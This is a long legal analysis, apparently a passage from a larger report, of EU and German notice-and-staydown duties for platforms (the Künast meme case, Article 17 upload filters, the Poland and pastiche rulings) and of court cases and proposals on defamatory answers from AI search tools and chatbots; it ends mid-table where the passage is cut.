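On 25 January 2024, the Frankfurt Higher Regional Court largely upheld the judgment (case 16 U 65/22). HateAid (2024), a press release from the organisation that supported Künast's lawsuit, explains how the appeal judges defined the duty. A meme with the same text is the same in substance even if its layout differs or someone has added graphic elements. The platform can recognise such a meme without an in-depth examination, because it only has to establish whether the post makes the same statement. The judges also accepted that only the platform could find the posts effectively and remove them in good time.

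Künast lost the €10,000 on appeal. According to HateAid, the duty to remove covers posts that were on the platform at the time of the April 2022 judgment. If so, the cut-off is earlier than the one in the regional court's order, which was the day the judgment became final. Versions uploaded during the long appeal would then fall outside the duty to remove.

The appeal court allowed both sides to appeal further because a host's duties towards equivalent content are of fundamental importance. In the meantime, on 4 March 2025 (case 16 W 10/25), it applied its approach to deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) in which a doctor well known from television appeared to advertise weight-loss products. He had alerted Meta to one video, and a nearly identical one appeared. The court granted him an interim injunction in part, holding that Meta should have blocked the second video without a new notice.

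The doctor's case was easier than Künast's. Someone who runs a fake advertisement rarely means it as criticism, so a matching video is less likely to be lawful. There was also less time to wait for a higher court, because a convincing fake medical recommendation can lead people to buy something harmful. But it would be harder to apply the same notice to an entirely new deepfake in which the doctor promotes another product in different words. The notice might cover it if the core of the original video is the false impression that he endorses a product, but he would have to complain again if the core is the particular endorsement.

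### Which versions of the meme count?

The next table applies the tests to the versions of Künast's meme. Some entries are inferences, because the Court of Justice has not yet considered the meme and the Frankfurt courts did not rule separately on every feature.

| Version | Court of Justice, 2019 test | Frankfurt Regional Court | Frankfurt appeal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels changed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
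| New layout, such as black bars or red underlining | Covered if the order specifies the photograph, name and quotation | Covered | Covered |
| New caption that takes the quotation as genuine | Uncertain, because someone may have to interpret the caption | Covered after human review | Covered if the post makes the same statement |
| Caption in which the user exposes the quotation as false | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, because the post makes a different statement |

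The effect of added criticism can depend on its target. One of the captioned posts attacked Künast and attributed a second statement to her, about police officers taking off their shoes in Muslim premises. The attack did not make the quotation less false, so the Frankfurt order still covered the post. However, Künast would need to establish separately that the second statement was unlawful.

Criticism of the meme makes the post lawful only if it changes what the post conveys. Under another copy, a commenter told the user to watch the whole discussion before spreading such pictures "like a virus". The user replied that she had her own opinion. She was still presenting the quotation as real, so the commenter's objection did not make her post lawful.

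A copy with a fact-checker's label is harder to classify. The second copy Künast reported had a label marking the quotation as false, but the user's caption called for her to leave Germany for good. Künast's proposed wording exempted only posts in which the person spreading the quotation "seriously" marked it as false. The regional court considered this exemption unnecessary because a post that exposes the falsehood does not create the unlawful impression. Under the court's approach, the copy is probably covered because the user endorsed the quotation, though a reader who noticed the label might not have been misled.

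The scope of the duty is least certain for posts with ambiguous captions. Suppose a user shares the meme with the caption "Did she really say this?" The user has not marked the quotation as false, and many readers will assume that it is genuine, which favours removal under the Frankfurt approach. But the user might be asking sincerely, and deciding whether they are requires the kind of interpretation that the 2019 test seems to exclude. If every post with a caption fell outside the duty, anyone could evade an order by typing a word above the picture. The three copies that Facebook's voluntary search had left online suggest that this would be a large gap.

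Künast's order also depends on the combination of picture and text. A text-only post claiming that she wants Germans to learn Turkish contains neither her photograph nor the quotation as the order describes it. The post might still repeat the unlawful message under German law, but a platform searching for the picture would not find it.

### The stay and *Russmedia*

The case reached the Federal Court of Justice on 18 February 2025. In HateAid's press release for the hearing, *Letzte Instanz BGH* (2025), Künast's lawyer Chan-jo Jun said the aim was a rule that one report is enough to have a false statement removed from the whole platform. *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks' liability for memes* (Etteldorf, 2025) reports Meta's objections that an order to remove content "similar in essence" was too vague and technically impossible to carry out, and that filtering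 on this scale could lead to overblocking.

The court suspended the case the same day to wait for the ruling in *Russmedia*, which concerned the false advertisement for sexual services on a Romanian marketplace. The Romanian court had asked, among other things, whether a host had to take measures against the copying and redistribution of advertisements. Twelve days before the German hearing, Szpunar, who was also Advocate General in *Russmedia*, had advised that a host did not have to, though he thought it should keep the personal data it processed secure from third parties. The ruling therefore seemed likely to favour platforms.

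The Court of Justice reached the opposite conclusion on 2 December 2025 (case C-492/23). It required the marketplace to check advertisements before publication and to guard against unlawful copying. These duties come from the GDPR and do not depend on a notice.

Loschelder's *EuGH* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, explains why the Court held the online marketplace Russmedia responsible for data a user had uploaded. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial benefit, and its terms of use gave it extensive rights to copy, alter and pass on what users posted. Russmedia also let people advertise anonymously, which made the abuse easier. The Court treated Russmedia and the advertiser as joint controllers, who share responsibility for the data but need not bear it equally.

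The safe harbour did not help Russmedia because the E-Commerce Directive excludes questions of data protection. Loschelder expects the same to apply under the Digital Services Act, which contains a similar exclusion. A claimant who can frame a complaint as a data-protection claim may therefore avoid the long argument about what the host knew about which posts.

It is doubtful whether the ruling fully applies to Facebook. Loschelder points out that Russmedia ran an advertising marketplace, whereas Künast's case concerns ordinary social network posts, so the courts need not treat them alike. Facebook does earn money from its users' posts, but checking posts about other people before publication would affect far more everyday speech than checking classified advertisements.

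The cases may also differ in the type of data involved. The pre-publication duties in *Russmedia* concern sensitive data, such as information about a person's health or sex life. The GDPR also treats data that reveal political opinions as sensitive, and the meme attributes a political opinion to Künast. The opinion is invented, but that may not matter, because the Romanian advertisement was also false. If this argument succeeded, however, a platform might have to check most posts that attribute political views to a named person. That would bring a large part of political debate under a rule that the Court developed for an advertisement about sexual services. A court would therefore have good reason to look for a narrower basis for deciding Künast's claim.

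### The questions referred in October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice resumed the case, VI ZR 64/24, on 27 October 2026. Schebitz (2026) explains in *BGH verhandelt Haftung von Facebook für Falschzitate* that both sides had appealed, so the court was considering both Künast's claim for damages and Meta's challenge to the order. Künast told the judges that a private individual could not hire 30 people to search for equivalent posts around the world, according to a news agency report that Nicolaus cites.

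The judges did not decide the appeals. They suspended the case again and referred questions on six points to the Court of Justice. An AFP report, published as Unternehmen-Heute's *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook*, describes the main ones:

- Is the operator of a social network fully responsible under data-protection law for posts that it publishes without editorial control?
- Can such an operator rely on the safe harbours in the E-Commerce Directive?
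- What criteria determine whether the network counts as a hosting service?
- Must the operator check similar content only automatically, or may it also have to examine the content manually and decide for itself whether it is unlawful?

The last question concerns the disagreement over captions. If automatic checks are enough, Meta will have to find the copies that software can match safely, and Künast will have to keep reporting many of the others. The Court could also accept human review but limit it to checking whether a post repeats a statement that a judge has found unlawful. This would support most of the Frankfurt judgments without requiring Meta to decide whether new allegations are true.

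Such a restriction would fit the purpose of the 2019 ruling better than a complete ban on human judgement. The Court of Justice wanted to prevent users from evading an order through small changes, without making hosts decide legal disputes. Deciding whether a caption exposes a known false quotation requires some interpretation, but much less than deciding whether an unfamiliar accusation is defamatory. In borderline cases, a tired moderator with hundreds of matches to review may still delete irony and genuine questions along with the lie.

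The data protection questions could have wider effects. If the Court holds that Facebook is a controller for its users' posts and cannot rely on the safe harbour for data-protection claims, Künast may not need the same-in-core rule. Jun told Nicolaus that he would also have welcomed a judgment, but that a ruling from Luxembourg would carry much more weight because courts in other EU countries would follow it. That influence also makes the case riskier for Künast, because a ruling limited to automatic checks would weaken the German approach to defamation well beyond her own case.

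## Article 17 of the EU Copyright Directive: preventing future uploads

The German courts derived their staydown duty from general liability principles, and a notice triggers it. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) writes a staydown duty into EU legislation and may also require a large platform to block a film before anyone has uploaded it.

Article 17 covers services that store large amounts of protected material uploaded by users, give the public access to it as one of their main purposes, and organise and promote it for profit. *Implementation of Art. 17 DSM Directive into German National Law* (Waiblinger and Pukas, 2022) gives YouTube and Vimeo as examples. The article does not cover online marketplaces, non-profit encyclopaedias or platforms for open-source software.

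Article 17(1) treats these services as making their users' uploads available to the public themselves, so they need the copyright owner's permission. Article 17(3) removes the hosting safe harbour for these acts. An ordinary host is protected until it learns of an infringement, but a service covered by Article 17 is liable for unlicensed uploads unless it can show that it met the conditions in paragraph 4.

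### Article 17(4), clause by clause

The conditions are cumulative:

| Provision | What the platform must do | What triggers the duty | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17(4)(a) | Make best efforts to obtain a licence | Giving access to protected works | Licensing |
| 17(4)(b) | Make best efforts to keep specific works unavailable | The rightsholder supplies the "relevant and necessary information" | Blocking in advance |
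| 17(4)(c), first half | Remove the notified works expeditiously | A sufficiently substantiated notice | Notice-and-takedown |
| 17(4)(c), second half | Make best efforts to prevent future uploads of those works | The same notice | Notice-and-staydown |

Clause (a) reflects the directive's main aim, to get platforms to pay for music and film. Rightsholders may refuse a licence, but if they grant one, it also covers users who act non-commercially or whose activity does not generate significant revenue. It is less clear whether the licence must cover the copies a platform makes on its own servers. The IPKat reports that an Advocate General found the text and history of Article 17 inconclusive on this point.

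The duty in clause (b) can arise before any infringement. A studio can send a platform a fingerprint of a film a week before its release, and the platform must then try to keep the film off the service. But the duty covers only "specific works", so the studio cannot ask the platform to block pirated films in general.

The first half of clause (c) adds little, because the E-Commerce Directive already required hosts to remove material on notice. The second half is the staydown duty, which requires best efforts to prevent "their future uploads". "Their" refers to the notified works, not the notified files, so the duty covers a renamed or re-encoded copy from another account, as in the RapidShare cases. The clause sets no end date, although the lack of a time limit was one reason France's highest civil court rejected a similar duty in 2012.

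Under paragraph 5, whether a platform has made "best efforts" depends partly on the size and audience of its service, the type of works, and the cost and availability of suitable tools. According to the recitals, a platform may in some cases be able to act only after a notice. Project DISCO, a blog linked to the platform industry, complained in 2020 that the term still raised many questions.

New services have lighter duties. A platform that has operated in the EU for less than three years and has an annual turnover below €10 million must seek licences and remove works on notice (takedown), but it need not block anything in advance. If it has more than 5 million monthly visitors, it must also try to prevent further uploads of works that rightsholders have reported (staydown).

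### The counterweights in paragraphs 7 to 9

Under paragraph 7, cooperation between platforms and rightsholders must not make lawful uploads unavailable. Every member state must also allow users to upload material for quotation, criticism and review, and for caricature, parody and pastiche. Before 2019, states could choose whether to adopt these exceptions.

Under paragraph 8, Article 17 must not lead to a general monitoring obligation. To correct mistakes, paragraph 9 requires platforms to offer a fast and effective complaints procedure. A human must review decisions to block or remove an upload, and rightsholders must justify their requests. Users must also have access to an out-of-court settlement body and to the courts.

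Article 17 requires platforms to make their best efforts to block infringing works, but paragraph 7 sets a stricter requirement that this blocking must not keep lawful works offline. If a filter cannot reliably distinguish the two, the text favours allowing a doubtful upload. Platforms have a financial incentive to block it, because a platform that blocks too little may owe damages to a film studio, while a user whose holiday video is wrongly blocked is unlikely to sue.

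### Poland's challenge

In May 2019, Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul clause (b) and the second half of clause (c). In *Poland v European Parliament and Council*, decided on 26 April 2022, the Court declined to consider these provisions separately, since removing them would have left a substantially different regime, much more favourable to platforms. It therefore examined whether Article 17 as a whole was valid.

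Poland argued that a platform cannot find the works it has to block without checking everything users want to upload, and that only automatic filters can do this. It said the filters would block posts as unlawful before anyone had seen them, including some lawful posts by mistake. Even if a complaint succeeded, a post about a current event might by then have lost its value. Poland also objected that the words "best efforts" gave platforms "carte blanche" in designing the filters.

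The Court agreed with Poland that Article 17 restricts free expression and that the EU legislature is responsible for the restriction, both of which the EU institutions had denied. In practice, Article 17 requires platforms to review uploads in advance, and large ones need automatic tools to do so. At the hearing, neither the institutions nor the states supporting them could name an alternative. The Court held that such filtering restricts an important means of sharing information, and that the restriction results directly from the liability rule the legislature chose.

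The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still permits a restriction that is set out in legislation, respects the essence of the right and is proportionate. The Court accepted the vague wording because technology changes and platforms should be free to choose measures that suit their resources. It found that paragraph 7 protected the essence of free expression by requiring lawful content to stay available. It also considered Poland's preferred alternative of licensing and takedown without the blocking duties. This would have restricted speech less, but the Court thought it would also have protected copyright less effectively.

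The Court relied on six safeguards in finding the rule proportionate:

1. Platforms may not use measures that filter and block lawful content when users upload it.
2. National law must permit uploads for purposes such as quotation, review, parody and pastiche, and platforms must tell users about the exceptions.
3. A platform is liable for failing to block a work only if the rightsholder has supplied the relevant and necessary information about it.
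4. The ban on general monitoring means that nobody can require a platform to block content if it would have to make an independent assessment to find it unlawful, a test the Court took from *Glawischnig-Piesczek*.
5. Users can complain, obtain human review and go to court.
6. The European Commission must discuss best practice with platforms, rightsholders and users' organisations, and issue guidance.

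The first and fourth safeguards matter most because they limit what a filter may do. The complaints procedure helps only after an upload has been blocked, so it cannot fully resolve Poland's objection about delay. The guidance is not binding. The Court expressly did not assess national laws or the measures that individual platforms adopt, which leaves room for later challenges.

### How much may a filter block after *Poland*?

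The Court repeated an earlier ruling that a filter is incompatible with free expression if it "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content. Taken literally, this could rule out most filters, because a fingerprint identifies a work but not whether its use is lawful. But the Court also accepted that large platforms need automatic tools. The sensible way to reconcile these positions is to allow automatic blocking only when a matching upload is very unlikely to be lawful, such as an entire new film with nothing added.

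Kluwer Copyright Blog's *CJEU upholds Article 17* (2022) similarly reads the judgment as allowing a filter to block an upload only if the infringement is manifest or a court has already established it. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe had proposed this limit. The Court did not use the word "manifest", but it held that platforms cannot be required to assess content independently, which has much the same effect.

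The Commission's guidance of June 2021, issued before the *Poland* judgment, let rightsholders "earmark" works whose unauthorised availability could cause them particular economic harm. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a platform that disregarded this information would be presumed to have breached its duty, even if the upload was not manifestly infringing. This is difficult to reconcile with *Poland*, because a work's commercial value does not help a platform decide whether a critic is quoting it lawfully. The Commission had acknowledged that the judgment might require it to revise the guidance.

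COMMUNIA (2022), an association that campaigns for users' rights in copyright, welcomed the judgment as a rejection of the entertainment industry's view that users' rights come second. The IPKat (2022) reads the judgment as meaning that member states may not add conditions that the directive does not contain. This matters for Germany, whose law turns the general guarantee in paragraph 7 into detailed rules on what platforms must leave online.

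### The German statute

*Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?* notes that Germany's parliament passed the *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (UrhDaG), an act on the copyright liability of content-sharing platforms, in May 2021, almost a year before the Court's judgment. The act took effect on 1 August 2021, according to the German government's official page on the reform, *Act to adapt copyright law*.

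The Act separates two kinds of blocking, which the German government's draft *Act on the Copyright Liability of Online Sharing Content Service Providers* (2021) calls "qualified" and "simple". Qualified blocking is content-based. A rightsholder supplies the information needed to recognise a work, and the platform must try to keep the work off the service from then on. In simple blocking, the platform blocks a specific unauthorised upload after receiving a notice about it. A rightsholder who also wants the work to stay down has to supply the information needed to recognise it, since a filter could not find the next copy from a web address alone.

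The most distinctive part of the Act presumes that certain uses are permitted. To qualify, an upload must contain only part of someone else's work and combine it with other material. It must also be a minor use, or the uploader must have flagged it as legally permitted. A qualifying upload goes online and normally stays there until the platform has dealt with any complaint.

The Act sets a separate limit on minor uses for each medium, measured by running time for film and sound, number of characters for text, and file size for images. Only uploaders who have no commercial purpose or earn insignificant income from the use can rely on these limits. Software can check whether an upload is within them but cannot decide whether something is a parody.

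The ceilings are only a rough guide to whether a use is lawful. A clip of a few seconds can contain the only goal of a football match, while a critic may need to quote a whole scene. The Act therefore makes the ceiling a presumption and not a licence, so a use can be unlawful below it or lawful above it. The draft also provides for payments to authors for uses that the law authorises, which compensates them for some of the extracts they cannot have blocked.

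### A 12-second film clip in a review

Suppose a critic uploads a six-minute video review of a new film to a large platform in Germany. The review includes a 12-second clip from the film, which she discusses. The studio has already sent the platform a digital fingerprint of the film and asked it to block unauthorised copies.

1. **Licence.** If the studio has licensed the film to the platform, and the critic earns no significant revenue from her video, the licence covers her and the video stays online. Assume that there is no licence.
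2. **Match.** The filter compares her upload with the fingerprint and finds the 12 seconds.
3. **Presumption.** The video uses only a small part of the film and combines it with her own commentary, so it can qualify as a presumably permitted use.
4. **Ceiling or flag.** If the clip is within the ceiling for film and her channel is not commercial, she need not do anything. Otherwise, the platform must tell her about the proposed block and let her flag the clip as a lawful quotation. The video goes online by either route, and the ceiling only determines whether she has to speak up first.
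5. **Complaint.** The platform informs the studio, which can object. The review normally remains available while the complaint is pending, and a person has to make the decision.
6. **Merits.** The reviewer now considers the quotation exception itself. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *All you need is dialogue* explains that a quotation must enter into a dialogue with the quoted work, for instance by illustrating a claim or defending an opinion. The critic's clip does so if she uses it to show why a scene fails. It probably doesn't if it merely plays behind the opening titles.

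If the critic wins, the studio's request to block the film remains in force and the staydown duty still covers the film, so the filter can stop someone who uploads all of it the next day. If she loses, the decision concerns only her use of the clip. Other reviews containing the same 12 seconds may still be lawful, because the exceptions apply to each use separately.

Under the American procedure, by contrast, the platform would normally take the review offline after a valid notice, and the critic would have to wait at least ten business days after her counter-notice for its return. The German rule makes the studio bear the delay. That is reasonable for a short clip, which is unlikely to replace a cinema ticket, but riskier when a few seconds contain most of what people would pay to see.

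### The pastiche ruling of April 2026

Paragraph 7 protects pastiche but does not define it. The Court of Justice defined the term on 14 April 2026, in a case about a music sample. In 1997, the producers of "Nur mir" copied about two seconds of a rhythm from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" and looped it. Kraftwerk's founders sued, and the litigation lasted more than 20 years. Germany introduced a pastiche exception on 7 June 2021, so the remaining question was whether the exception covered such a sample from that date.

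According to the CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026), a pastiche must evoke an existing work, be noticeably different from it, and use some of its characteristic elements to engage in an artistic or creative dialogue that is "recognisable as such". The dialogue may be an imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. It is enough that someone familiar with the original can recognise the pastiche, whatever the creator intended.

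The Court also held that pastiche is not a catch-all exception for every creative use and does not cover plagiarism or hidden imitation. The German courts still had to apply the test to "Nur mir".

The ruling interpreted an older copyright directive and was not about filters. But Article 17 also uses the word "pastiche", and Advocate General Emiliou had described the case as important for its protection of user uploads. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Is Pastiche an Autonomous Concept of EU Copyright Law?* reports that the parties mentioned upload filters at the hearing but said little of substance about them.

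The ruling, read together with *Poland*, limits what Article 17 can require filters to block. A fingerprint may detect a two-second sample, but it cannot determine whether the new song engages in a recognisable dialogue with the old one. Someone who knows the original has to listen to both. Platforms cannot be required to make this kind of independent assessment before an upload, so Article 17 cannot oblige them to block the song automatically merely because it contains the sample.

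Consider three uploads that use the same recording:

| Upload | Could it be pastiche? | May Article 17 require an automatic block? |
|---|---|---|
| The complete recording under a new title | No, because it is not noticeably different | Yes, if the rightsholder has supplied the necessary information |
| A new song that openly loops and transforms a short sample | Possibly, if the dialogue is recognisable | No, because someone has to assess the dialogue |
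| A new song that hides the sample to pass it off as original | No, because the imitation is concealed | Probably not, because establishing concealment also takes an assessment |

The answers in the last column are inferences from the two judgments. The third row shows that a filter is allowed to block only some of the content that infringes copyright. The rightsholder can still send a notice about the hidden sample and sue if the platform wrongly refuses to remove it.

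The test is slightly easier to administer because intention is irrelevant. Moderators do not have to work out what an uploader intended, and users cannot turn a plain copy into a pastiche by labelling it one. However, *All you need is dialogue* warns that the dialogue requirement is open-ended and depends on the facts, so only further cases will clarify it. It also questions what is left of the separate parody exception if humorous engagement already counts as pastiche. The overlap hardly matters for a platform, since Article 17(7) protects both.

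### Evidence from practice

There is still little evidence on how well Article 17 works, partly because member states were slow to implement it. The European Commission's *Assessment of the impact of Article 17(6) of Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2024) reports that only four met the deadline of 7 June 2021. The last member state notified its legislation in August 2024.

The assessment covered only the lighter rules for new services. Of the 23 member states that answered the Commission, only one had identified a service that qualified. France had looked for such services and found none. A separate consultation produced 37 responses, mostly from rightsholders and their organisations. One group representing start-ups took part, but no platform did.

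The start-up group argued that blocking and removal were particularly burdensome for small companies, while some rightsholders claimed that every company could afford the technology. Neither side supplied evidence. Fourteen respondents representing rightsholders feared that services would abuse the lighter rules, for example by changing their legal form to remain "new", but their examples were anecdotal. The Commission concluded that it could say little more with such limited information. The absence of reported complaints and court cases is equally uninformative, because hardly anyone could name a service to complain about.

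Better data on wrongful blocking exist for Content ID, but YouTube introduced that system long before Article 17, so the data do not show what the directive changed. A useful test would compare how many of the same lawful uploads each platform blocks in Germany and in a country without Germany's ceilings or flags.

Academic critics of Article 17 focus on the checking of uploads before they are published. Metzger and Senftleben (2024) write in *Understanding Article 17* that the provision departs from notice-and-takedown and that filtering under it treats every upload as suspicious. Guler Guzel argues in *Between Compliance and Control* that upload filters often interfere disproportionately with free expression and that national legislation should address this.

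### The review and the competing demands

The Commission could not begin its full review of the directive before June 2026. To prepare, it issued a call for evidence on 18 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026). The call asked how the 2019 rules had worked and what else the EU should change. It drew 432 responses, according to the Authors' Rights Initiative's *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright* (2026).

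Writers and their organisations had hoped that the directive would move money from platforms to creators. The European Writers' Council's *EWC Position Paper on the 5th Anniversary of the entry into force* (2026) begins its assessment of the whole directive with "Thanks for nothing!" Writers could be disappointed even if the filters worked, because clause (a) requires platforms to try to obtain a licence but doesn't require them to reach a deal. A platform can therefore block every upload of a novel and still pay its author nothing.

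User groups want stronger and more uniform safeguards. COMMUNIA's *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026) examines how member states turned user protections into concrete rules, and finds that they have only partly harmonised the exception for caricature, parody and pastiche. The European Pirate Party's *Consultation Feedback on CDSM* (2026) complains that the directive has fragmented the law it was meant to harmonise. The same video could stay online in Germany while a decision is pending but disappear at once in a neighbouring country.

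The platforms' position is harder to document. Their main public objection was that "best efforts" is too vague to plan for, but that objection dates from before *Poland*, and the Court has since accepted the vagueness as a form of flexibility. Large platforms may also have less reason to object now, because they already own the filters that a new competitor would have to build or buy.

The Commission seems reluctant to reopen the compromise. Szczepanski's *Copyright* (2026) reports that it prefers a separate, targeted initiative over amending the 2019 directive. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) lists AI, piracy of live events and other time-sensitive content, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research, but not Article 17, as the subjects of the consultation that followed in September.

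## Removal requests and opt-outs addressed to AI models

The duties described so far concern content that platforms store, such as a film, a meme or an advertisement. A false answer from an AI model is harder to remove because the software composes it when someone asks. LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court judgment about AI answers in a search engine, notes that each query produces a new text, so nobody can reliably reproduce an earlier one.

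A person who finds a false answer about herself from an AI model has no web address to report. Deleting the answer from one user's chat history doesn't prevent the next user from receiving the same accusation in different words. To be useful, her request has to identify the false claim and cover equivalent versions in future answers.

### The Munich judgment on Google's AI Overviews

In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for a scam produced an "AI Overview", the summary Google places above its ordinary results. Google's autocomplete had suggested the combination. The overview began with "yes" and called the publisher known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to other companies and accused it of luring customers into subscription traps and often changing its name. A second search six days later produced similar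 accusations, including that the publisher issued bills based on telephone calls that had never taken place.

LG München I (2026), the regional court's judgment of 28 May 2026 (case 26 O 869/26), describes how Google responded to complaints from the publisher and a subsidiary. On 2 February their lawyers sent Google a letter and also emailed it. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February the search still returned a text that was similar in its main points. Google asked for more information two weeks later. The overviews eventually changed, and some warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

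Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information. It wanted its overviews to fall under the rule that German courts apply to ordinary search engines, which have to act only after notice of an obvious infringement. The court refused because the overview answered the question in new wording, arranged the supposed warning signs under headings and included advice on what to do, rather than just listing links. Google had chosen to offer this function and controlled the algorithms behind it.

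Above all, the overview made claims that appeared in none of its sources. No linked page connected the publisher with the other companies, and the first article cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher. If the court had treated the overview as third-party content, the publisher would have had nobody to sue for these claims, because no website had made them. This is the strongest part of the judgment. Google's answer that users could check the links was weaker, since a summary is of little use if readers have to verify all of it.

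The court therefore held Google directly responsible and did not apply the safe harbour for hosts. It did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained by email and through the form. But it refused to limit Google's duty to obvious infringements, since Google can compare an overview with the underlying pages without contacting their owners.

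### What the injunction covers

The injunction lists eight claims about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary. It cites the January overviews as examples but does not depend on the search terms that produced them. An overview that made the same accusation in new words would probably breach it under the same-in-core rule.

The court rejected two further requests. The publisher had not shown that the claim that it worked with a particular debt collector was false. It also asked the court to ban a statement about dubious subscription sales and debt collection that neither overview contained. Readers might have drawn that conclusion, but the court would not prohibit an opinion they had formed themselves. A claimant therefore has to choose carefully which claims to challenge, but need not predict the wording.

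Google also argued that there was no danger of repetition, because the system had changed through machine learning and no longer displayed the original text. The court replied that the overviews vary, so the accusations might return even on Google's account. Unlike a host that can show it has deleted a post, Google could show only that recent searches had not produced the claims. It had also not given a binding promise backed by a penalty. The court declined to limit the injunction to Germany.

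Google will appeal the judgment, according to Foo's Reuters report of 12 June 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*. In a statement to The Decoder, reported in *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, the company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not about how AI Overviews work in general.

### Berlin and Aachen

Four days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin court took a different view of how much control a search operator has. A perfume company wanted to stop AI answers from naming its brands when users asked for cheaper imitations. Under EU trademark law, the company had to show that the operator used the brand names in its own commercial communication and controlled that use. The court found neither, reasoning that the operator did not steer the content of the answers and only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's information.

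The two results are compatible because trademark law and personality rights have different requirements, and the perfume company expressly did not rely on a failure to act after notice. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the cases and sees a common principle that a provider loses most of the protection for intermediaries if the output counts as the provider's own statement. Still, the courts describe similar technology in ways that are hard to reconcile.

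The Berlin judgment is more helpful on scope. The operator objected that the perfume company had not listed the web pages behind the answers. LG Berlin II replied that the company would need to list them only if it wanted to stop the software from using particular search results. The company wanted to ban the brand names whatever the source, so its request was precise enough without the list.

In September, the regional court in Aachen followed the Munich approach in a case about "AI Mode", Google's conversational search function. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes how Google's software confused a doctor with another former professor and attributed to the doctor a criminal conviction, a suspension from work and several employment disputes. The doctor wrote to Google on 28 August, the day he found out, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's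 letter also failed, and a search with additional terms produced similar texts.

On 24 September the court prohibited the three versions he had challenged. It thought that Google could easily have checked his complaint by putting his objections to its own AI, and that the AI would have found the statements false. This check may not work reliably in general, because a model can also defend a claim it has invented or give in to an unfounded objection. But the court's point was fair here, since Google had refused to do anything.

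### Robby Starbuck's lawsuits against Meta and Google

Notice also matters in American defamation law, where a public figure who sues must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An AI company will rarely know in advance that its model will invent a crime about a particular person, but a complaint can give it that knowledge.

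Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Meta over false statements about him by its chatbot, Meta AI. In the complaint, *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), he states that he contacted the company's executives and lawyers as soon as he learned of the statements and asked Meta to retract them, investigate the cause and introduce safeguards. Meta allegedly let the chatbot spread false information about him for months. According to a passage quoted in Value the Markets' *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck sues Meta over AI responses about him*, the company then "fixed" the problem by wiping his name from the written responses.

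If this account is right, Meta's remedy was late and too broad. Starbuck wanted the chatbot to stop making certain false claims, but a block on his name also removes accurate answers about his films. The parties settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on the dispute. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and reducing "hallucinations" (information that a model makes up).

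He sued Google two months later, and that case is still useful for understanding the scope of a notice. The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) sets out his allegations, which the court had to assume were true at that stage. In December 2023 he complained publicly about false statements by Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. A Google employee tried to help him but resigned the following February, telling him she had been unsuccessful. His letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025 reached the company's legal department. Between 14 August and 17 October, Google's AI tools produced 22 false statements about him.

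Some of the 22 statements repeated each other. Four placed Starbuck at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and many accused him of sexual assault. Others were new inventions, such as a story that he had shot a man in the leg. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because Starbuck had not disclosed what his letters said. The court refused on 24 July 2026. The judge reasoned that the letters could have identified the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible for the outputs. Starbuck still has to prove this.

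How much Google knew could depend on the contents of the letters. If they mentioned only the riot, Google would have known that this claim was false, but not necessarily that its software would later invent a shooting. Starbuck could answer that Google knew in general that its tools kept making up crimes about him. American copyright courts rejected a similar argument in *Viacom v. YouTube* and required knowledge of specific infringements. Starbuck's argument is stronger because the falsehoods all concern one named person and Google's own product generates them.

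The case also raises the question of whether a complaint about one product covers its successor. Google, which had merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024, argued that complaints about Bard proved nothing about Gemini. The court declined to disregard the complaints because the two tools might share a design.

In an earlier case without notice, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the company after both sides had gathered evidence. The Delaware Superior Court points out that the plaintiff in *Walters* had nothing to show that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false.

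### Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal

In *Large Libel Models?*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposes that an AI company notified of a specific falsehood should have to take reasonable steps to stop its software from producing it again. He loosely compares this to notice-and-takedown under the DMCA, but the duty is closer to staydown because it applies to future answers to any user.

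The Volokh Conspiracy's 2023 post *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* describes how an AI company could remove claims it knows to be false from a model's answers. The company would keep a table of these claims, and a separate program would compare each finished answer with the table and delete any match. The company would not have to alter the model, and would add only one entry to the table for each new complaint.

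Volokh limits the duty to claims that the company can check. It can easily check, for example, whether a quotation appears in any publication. He would not expect the company to investigate when a credible newspaper has made an accusation and the person concerned disputes it. This resembles the Court of Justice's rule that a host need not make an independent assessment, but Volokh does expect some checking, much as a reporter has to look into a denial before printing a story.

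He concedes that the filter might block a sentence that mentions the person without repeating the accusation, or miss one that repeats it in slightly different words. He considers these errors acceptable because most harm arises when people simply look up someone's name, not when they try to get around a filter. This reasoning is plausible for deliberate evasion but less reassuring for accidental variation, because the software can rephrase the accusation without any effort from the user.

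### Filters, corrected sources and unlearning

A company can intervene after the model has written an answer, in the material the model consults, or in the model itself. These methods achieve different degrees of scope:

| Method | Scope if it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
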